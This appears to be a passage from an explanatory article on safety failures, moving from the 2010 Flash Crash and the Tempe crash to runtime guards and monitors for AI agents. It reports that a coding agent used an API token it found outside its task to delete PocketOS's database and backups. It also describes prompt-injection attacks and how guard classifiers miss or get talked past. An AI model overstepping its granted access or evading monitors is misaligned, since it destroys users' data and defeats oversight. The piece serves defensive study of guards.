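| 2:32 p.m. | An investment fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
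| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce the holdings they have built up |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for 5 s |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |

The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. Its designers had in effect assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders were rapidly passing contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding many buyers who would hold on to them.

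Suppose 1,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program sells 9% of that number, or 90, in the next. If fast traders then resell the same contracts to one another until the volume reaches 10,000, the program sells 900, even though investors want no more contracts than before. Automatic sales can push the price down and prompt further sales, as in the cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025. Faster trading would have made volume, the program's mistaken measure of demand, rise sooner.

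The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the five-second pause. The pause gave traders time to reconsider and place new orders, and nobody had to forecast how far the price would fall. But we can't tell from one pause how much of the recovery it caused, since no second market kept trading under the same conditions.

When prices changed sharply, many firms' own systems stopped trading, which removed offers to buy and sell individual shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, including some at a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled them. A pause can help when it gives everyone time to return, but if individual firms withdraw while trading continues, the remaining orders may execute at absurd prices.

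Researchers still disagree about what made the market so fragile. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that orders had become increasingly one-sided in the hours beforehand, making it risky for market makers to keep trading. They said their measure of this imbalance could have given a warning. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disputed this, finding that the measure peaked only after the crash.

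Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded similarly on the preceding days. This fits a system whose ordinary behaviour becomes harmful when a large seller arrives. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on a breakdown in the links between markets. Traders normally buy in one market and sell in another when prices diverge, which lets buyers elsewhere absorb selling in E-Minis, but this was no longer possible during the crash.

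In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, the offence of misleading other traders with such orders. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) found it unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, and blamed the large sale in an already fragile market. Traders can still use false orders to trigger a fast response on purpose, just as someone can lock another person's account by entering wrong passwords.

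### What accident files leave out

Detailed logs can be strong evidence of how an accident happened. In Tempe, they show that the sensors detected the woman. Logs are much weaker evidence of how often the underlying failures occur, because investigators usually study only cases that ended in an accident.

Studying only accidents can make foresight look more important than it is. Suppose a machine meets 1,000 dangers. In 900 of them a fast reaction is enough, and the machine handles 99%. In the other 100 it has to predict what someone will do, and it handles 80%. It then has 9 accidents from poor reactions and 20 from poor predictions. Poor prediction accounts for about two-thirds of the accidents, though only a tenth of the dangers required prediction. The accident files omit the 891 dangers that the machine's fast reactions handled.

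Uber's records include the number of uneventful trips, which is rare in accident reports. Its cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times. One fatal crash in that many trips gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million trips. Even that range is valid only if the route was chosen for study before the crash, but people study it because of the crash.

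A remedy also needs testing on uneventful trips. Uber reported that removing the one-second delay did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. That result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence before anyone dies. Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* (2012) describes one over Japan on 31 January 2001, seventeen months before the Überlingen collision. A trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines aircraft an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The pilots saw each other just in time, and all 677 people on board the two aircraft survived, some with serious injuries. When two other aircraft collided over Überlingen, international rules still did not specify whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS.

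## Runtime guards around AI agents

An AI agent acts by sending commands to other software, for instance to edit a file, query a database or make a payment. A runtime guard can intercept each command before it takes effect. Most such guards follow the same steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The guard compares the action with a set of rules, or passes it to a classifier, a model that labels actions as acceptable or dangerous.
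3. The guard allows the action, blocks it or halts the agent. After a block, the agent usually receives the reason and can try something else.

A guard in this position has an advantage over a car's emergency brakes because a command can usually wait while the guard checks it, whereas a pedestrian keeps walking while the car's computer works. The database is just as safe if the guard takes an hour as if it takes a millisecond, so the guard's latency mainly affects cost and convenience. The exceptions are tasks whose surroundings keep changing, such as the games that kept running while a language model planned. In other tasks, the hard part is recognising which commands are harmful.

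*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing a guard's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to the son goes through, but if the agent has picked an employee who is also called Bob, the user has to confirm the transfer. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a different action or make the language model re-examine its plan.

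In tests, AgentSpec's rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and every hazardous action in ten categories of household task, with milliseconds of delay. The rules are reactive, so the foresight has to come from whoever writes them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household agent, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

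### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single command removed both the database and the backups stored with it (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*).

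According to The Daily WTF, the agent had run into a problem and decided to delete a storage volume and recreate it. It needed an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that nobody at the company knew the token could also delete volumes.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the cloud provider Railway, shows the command as a single web request containing the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway carried out such requests immediately, so even an alarm that went off within a millisecond of the agent sending it would have left PocketOS no time to react. A guard could have held the request for as long as necessary before it was sent.

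A guard could have stopped the command without a forecast, because the command's action was clear from its name. A rule requiring a person to confirm every deletion of a storage volume would have been enough if it covered web requests. A rule that checked only for the usual file-deletion commands would have missed this one.

The guard also has to cover every route by which the agent can act. The safety proofs in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) explicitly assume this. In their design, the language model can only request actions. A separate program checks each request against the company's policies and the true state of its systems, and only that program can carry it out. This design added a median delay of 12.4 ms and prevented every unsafe action in their benchmark. The assumption fails if an agent finds a powerful access token and can send its own web requests.

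Railway later recovered the data, although PocketOS could not have relied on that. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel, while deletions by API command had no such delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. If the delay had covered API deletions at the time, an engineer who read the logs the next morning could have cancelled this one.

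### Checking between steps

Some monitors read an agent's log only after the task is over. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an autopsy in *PROACT-Agent*. Their guard, also called PROACT-Agent, runs during the task, after each tool result and before the language model selects its next action. If the guard classifies the situation as unsafe, it ends the task.

The researchers trained the guard on logs of earlier tasks. They cut each log into a series of ever longer openings and used language models to label the first opening at which the agent should have stopped. The full collection contains 155,780 labelled openings in English and Chinese. On logs from sources left out of the training, the guard found the exact stopping point in 90.6% of unsafe tasks, compared with 60.4% for the better of two existing guards. Neither existing guard had been trained on this collection. Also,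 nobody has systematically checked whether people would choose the same stopping points as the language models.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions for an agent in something it reads, such as a web page. The harm comes from what the agent does next, so these checks, which run between reading and acting, are early enough to prevent it. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, attacks succeeded in 2,173 of 10,439 cases (20.8%) without the guard and in 42 (0.4%) with it. These counts exclude attacks meant only to stop the agent working, because a guard that ends the task would help them succeed. The guard also stopped 7 of 97 harmless tasks, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

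Jia and colleagues acknowledge that PROACT-Agent cannot undo a tool call that has already returned a result. At PocketOS, its last chance to intervene would have come after the agent found the token and before it wrote the deletion command. The guard would have had to infer from a search for passwords that the agent was about to do something destructive, which requires a model of the agent's intent. Detecting the danger is easier for a guard that sees the proposed command. Reading logs afterwards is still useful for learning which mistakes agents make and for collecting examples to train guards like this one.

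### Error rates in daily use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a guard that checks commands before they run. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve most commands. Users approved 93% of them, and Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, partly because version control keeps a history of the edits. A classifier checks most other actions.

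The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at greater length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the stages on real actions by its employees' agents, on "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on simulated data theft.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Data theft missed (1,000 tested) |
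|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The extra reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The trade-off makes sense for most commands, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm. For an irreversible command, a miss can do far more harm than several false alarms, so a cautious user might prefer the first stage's decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person to take over.

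In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier can only tell whether the request covers that by inferring what the user intended. Neither a faster check nor a better forecast of the command's effects would fix this error.

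Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also hides the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, after comparing it with human reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who each received one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They could take their time over each request,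 but many seem to have approved them out of habit.

Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at PocketOS would have had. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. An upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. Ambiguous authorisation may be much harder to handle. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test, built around targets close to the authorised ones, in which auto mode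 missed 81% of unauthorised actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When every step is allowed

A guard can approve every step of a task and still let the agent cause a disaster. Suppose a company can restore its database from either last night's backup or a snapshot taken this morning. It asks an agent to free disk space and repair a slow customer table. The company's rules allow routine maintenance, including pausing jobs, deleting surplus backups and rebuilding tables.

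| Step | Why it looks acceptable | Copies left to restore from |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tonight's backup during the repair | Someone can switch it on again | 2 |
| Delete last night's backup to free space | A newer snapshot exists | 1 |
| Delete this morning's snapshot, which has the label "temporary" | Removing temporary files is routine | 0 |
| Empty the customer table and reload it from an exported file | This is a normal way to rebuild a table | 0 |

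If the exported file is incomplete, the missing customer records are gone. A guard that checks each command by itself cannot distinguish these four commands from ordinary maintenance. It could prevent the loss by blocking all of them, but then the agent could not do its job.

A guard that also checks the state of the system could block any action that would leave the company without a recent, tested copy of its data. This rule would block the third step without requiring the guard to predict the fourth or work out why the agent was deleting backups. Similarly, a safety filter lets a robot move only if it would still be able to brake safely. Someone has to think of the rule in advance and keep the guard's information about backups accurate.

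Waiting until the fourth step would be riskier, because by then a disk failure could destroy the data even if the agent did nothing more. Halting the agent isn't always safe either. Halting it between emptying the table and reloading it would leave the company with an empty table.

Other precautions work even if the guard approves everything:

- **Permissions** limit what the agent can do. If the agent's token cannot delete backups, the second and third steps fail. A token that could only manage domains would have protected PocketOS.
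- **Delays** leave time to undo a mistake. If deletions take effect after 48 hours, both copies still exist when the reload fails a few minutes later. They may be gone if nobody notices the missing records until the third day.
- **Separate backups**, in an account that the agent cannot reach, survive whatever it does in the main one. They may still be out of date, or fail when someone tries to restore them.

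These measures work best together. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 destructive mistakes a year and a classifier misses 17 of them. If staff notice 90% of those within the 48 hours, 1.7 a year remain. If a separate backup can repair 95% of the rest, the company suffers a permanent loss about once every 12 years. This calculation assumes the measures fail independently. At PocketOS, a single command deleted both the data and the backups, so the backups added no protection.

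Delays and backups don't protect against leaks. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each action can look routine, but together they expose confidential information. Deleting the link afterwards doesn't help if someone has already read the file. A rule could check whether a file is confidential before the agent publishes it, but only if someone has labelled the file correctly.

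### Estimating where a task is heading

Predictive guards try to recognise when an agent is heading towards harm before it takes the harmful step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Markov chain, a model with a limited number of states and a fixed probability of moving from one to another. ProbGuard learns these probabilities from records of earlier tasks. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the current state, calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

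One of their examples is a household robot that may leave a lit stove unattended for at most 10 minutes. The following probabilities are invented for illustration:

- With the stove on and the robot in the kitchen, the next change is that the robot switches off the stove (80%) or leaves the kitchen (20%).
- With the stove on and the robot away, the next change is that the robot returns (60%), switches off the stove remotely (10%) or stays away too long (30%).

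Let *k* be the chance of an eventual violation when the robot is in the kitchen, and *w* the chance when it is away. Then

*k* = 0.2*w* and *w* = 0.3 + 0.6*k*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *w* = 0.3 + 0.12*w*, so *w* is about 34% and *k* about 7%. The robot has a 93% chance of staying safe while it is in the kitchen and a 66% chance once it leaves. A guard with a threshold of 90% intervenes as soon as the robot leaves, while one with a threshold of 50% doesn't intervene until the violation has happened.

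The calculation depends only on the present state. If the robot is much more likely to forget the stove after answering the door, the model does not capture this unless "answered the door" is part of the state. In the database example, a chain that tracked only the type of the latest command would not show whether any backups were left. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out such information can make the estimates wrong.

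ProbGuard was tested on a simulated household agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. The guard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions.

| Response | Intervenes if chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
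| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented almost all the unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warnings led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more useful work than stopping at the 50% threshold, because the agent could correct itself and continue.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, where it gave some warning before every violation. The longest average warning, 38.7 s, came at a threshold of 70%, but at that setting the guard also raised an alarm in every safe test drive, so its alarms didn't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones. At a threshold of 30% it raised no false alarms, but its average warning was under a second in three of the seven scenarios, including 0.34 s in one collision scenario. Even a car that instantly began braking at 8 m/s² would slow by only about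 6 mph in that time, and ProbGuard itself takes about 0.1 s to run.

ProbGuard learned each model from 30 recorded runs. The researchers calculated that a formal guarantee of accuracy would require at least 185 runs for the car and 530 for the household agent. The results therefore support the method's usefulness in these simulations, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

DreamGuard looks ahead using a small neural network instead of a hand-made list of states. The network keeps a compressed summary of the task so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From that prediction, it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that has been building up over several steps. When the scores are high, the guard blocks or holds the action.

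Each DreamGuard check takes 25 ms on average. In the same tests, SafePred, a guard that asks a language model to predict an action's consequences, took between 7 and 20 s per check. For a task with 100 actions, DreamGuard adds 2.5 s and SafePred about 12 minutes or more. A fast guard can therefore check every action without annoying users so much that they switch it off, but its predictions can still be wrong.

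DreamGuard's accuracy depended on how closely the test resembled its training. On new tasks from SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, it caught 96.3% of unsafe tasks and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, it caught 76.9% and raised false alarms on 29.4%. If one task in 100 were unsafe, it would raise about four false alarms for every unsafe task it caught on SafetyDrift, and about 38 on AgentDojo. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the guard with data from the setting where a company plans to use it.

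DreamGuard also gave early warnings less often outside its training benchmark, SafetyDrift. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe tasks on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8% on a benchmark of security attacks. Many dangers in the second benchmark appear suddenly, so there may be little to notice beforehand, but a guard that blocks the hazardous step itself would still act in time.

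### Do predictions make agents safer?

A predictive guard can improve an agent's safety score for reasons other than good predictions, such as making the agent stop more often or think again. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate these effects. They ran four language models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could ask another model to predict an action's consequences but could ignore the answer. In the third, the guard blocked any action predicted to be too risky, and the agent had to propose another.

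The table gives the scores for the digital tasks, out of 100. The safety score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, data and the flow of information.

| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, binding | Completion, no prediction | Completion, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
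| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Binding predictions raised the safety scores of all four models, while advice raised two scores and lowered two. The usual permissions and tool restrictions applied in every condition, so binding predictions improved the scores beyond what those precautions achieved alone.

The size of the gain is less certain. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without predictions three times, once as the baseline for each of three predictors, and it scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. A difference of two points may therefore be due to chance, which makes Gemini's gain of 2.7 doubtful. Qwen gained 8.3 points when a copy of Qwen made the predictions, but only 2.7 with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek. Advice lowered Qwen's score in all three comparisons.

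In the household tasks, even binding predictions did not consistently help. The share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, but GLM's share fell from 28.3% to 21.2%, and the other two models' shares fell slightly.

Binding predictions also increased token use. An average digital task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with binding ones, 6.3 times as many. Household tasks used about 3.2 times as many. The increase comes from using a large language model as the predictor and would not apply to a small network like DreamGuard's.

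### Why advice can backfire

Agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of the digital tasks, depending on the model. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that a wrong prediction of "no risk" could make an agent less cautious than it would have been without advice. In one case, an agent preparing to publish something asked for a prediction, was told there was no risk, and published without checking further. In other recordings, agents noticed dangers without any outside prediction. A few examples can't establish how often advice reduces an agent's caution.

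ProbGuard's warnings were also advice, but they reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 14.1%. Whenever the estimated risk was too high, the guard added a warning without being asked and named the rule the agent was at risk of breaking. It added nothing otherwise, so the agent never received assurance that an action was safe. This may explain the better result, but the two studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would give the same agent the same predictions, once as warnings only and once as warnings and reassurances.

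### How far ahead the predictions worked

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions against recordings of tasks with known outcomes. The models predicted whether the proposed action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Several models missed many more violations when predicting later actions, although some predictions improved again further ahead.

Overall accuracy could hide these misses. If 10 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that never warns is right 90% of the time. A company choosing a guard therefore needs to know what share of dangerous actions it catches, as well as its overall accuracy.

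This is difficult partly because the guard must predict both what the agent will do next and whether that would be harmful. In the database example, deleting last night's backup is dangerous only if the agent later deletes the snapshot too. When the guard looks four steps ahead, it is mostly predicting the agent's choices. A rule that the agent must keep one good backup removes the need for that prediction, but only for a danger that someone has already thought of.

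### Wrong predictions, higher scores

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the explanation of the risk in the predictions given to Qwen with unrelated text. The safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. The agent therefore did not need a meaningful explanation to behave more safely. The predictions may still have been useful, because the guard used the original judgement of whether the action was risky when deciding whether to block it.

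The researchers then reversed the guard's judgements, so that it tended to block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, the highest of all, but the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that can hardly do anything has few chances to break a rule, so a guard's safety score means little unless its developer also reports how much work the agent completed.

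It is hard to say how much of any gain came from the predictions, because the experiments did not include a guard that blocked actions at random, equally often, or an agent that used the extra tokens to reconsider its own plans. Critics of predictive guards can therefore argue that the gains come from blocking and retrying, whatever the guard predicts. That cannot easily explain Qwen's result with ordinary binding predictions, since its safety rose by 8.3 points and its completion fell by only 1.2. The explanation is more plausible for GLM, which gained 10.1 points of safety but lost 8.4 of completion. The researchers also did not compare predictive guards with extra rules or tighter permissions, so their results don't show that those would have worked better.

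Finally, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's predictions with the results of a trial run. The guard carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the system and checked the result before deciding whether to allow it. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with Qwen's predictions, and violations still occurred later in some tasks. More accurate knowledge of the next step therefore did not visibly improve safety. A trial run of the second step in the database example would likewise have correctly shown that the database still worked and that one copy remained.
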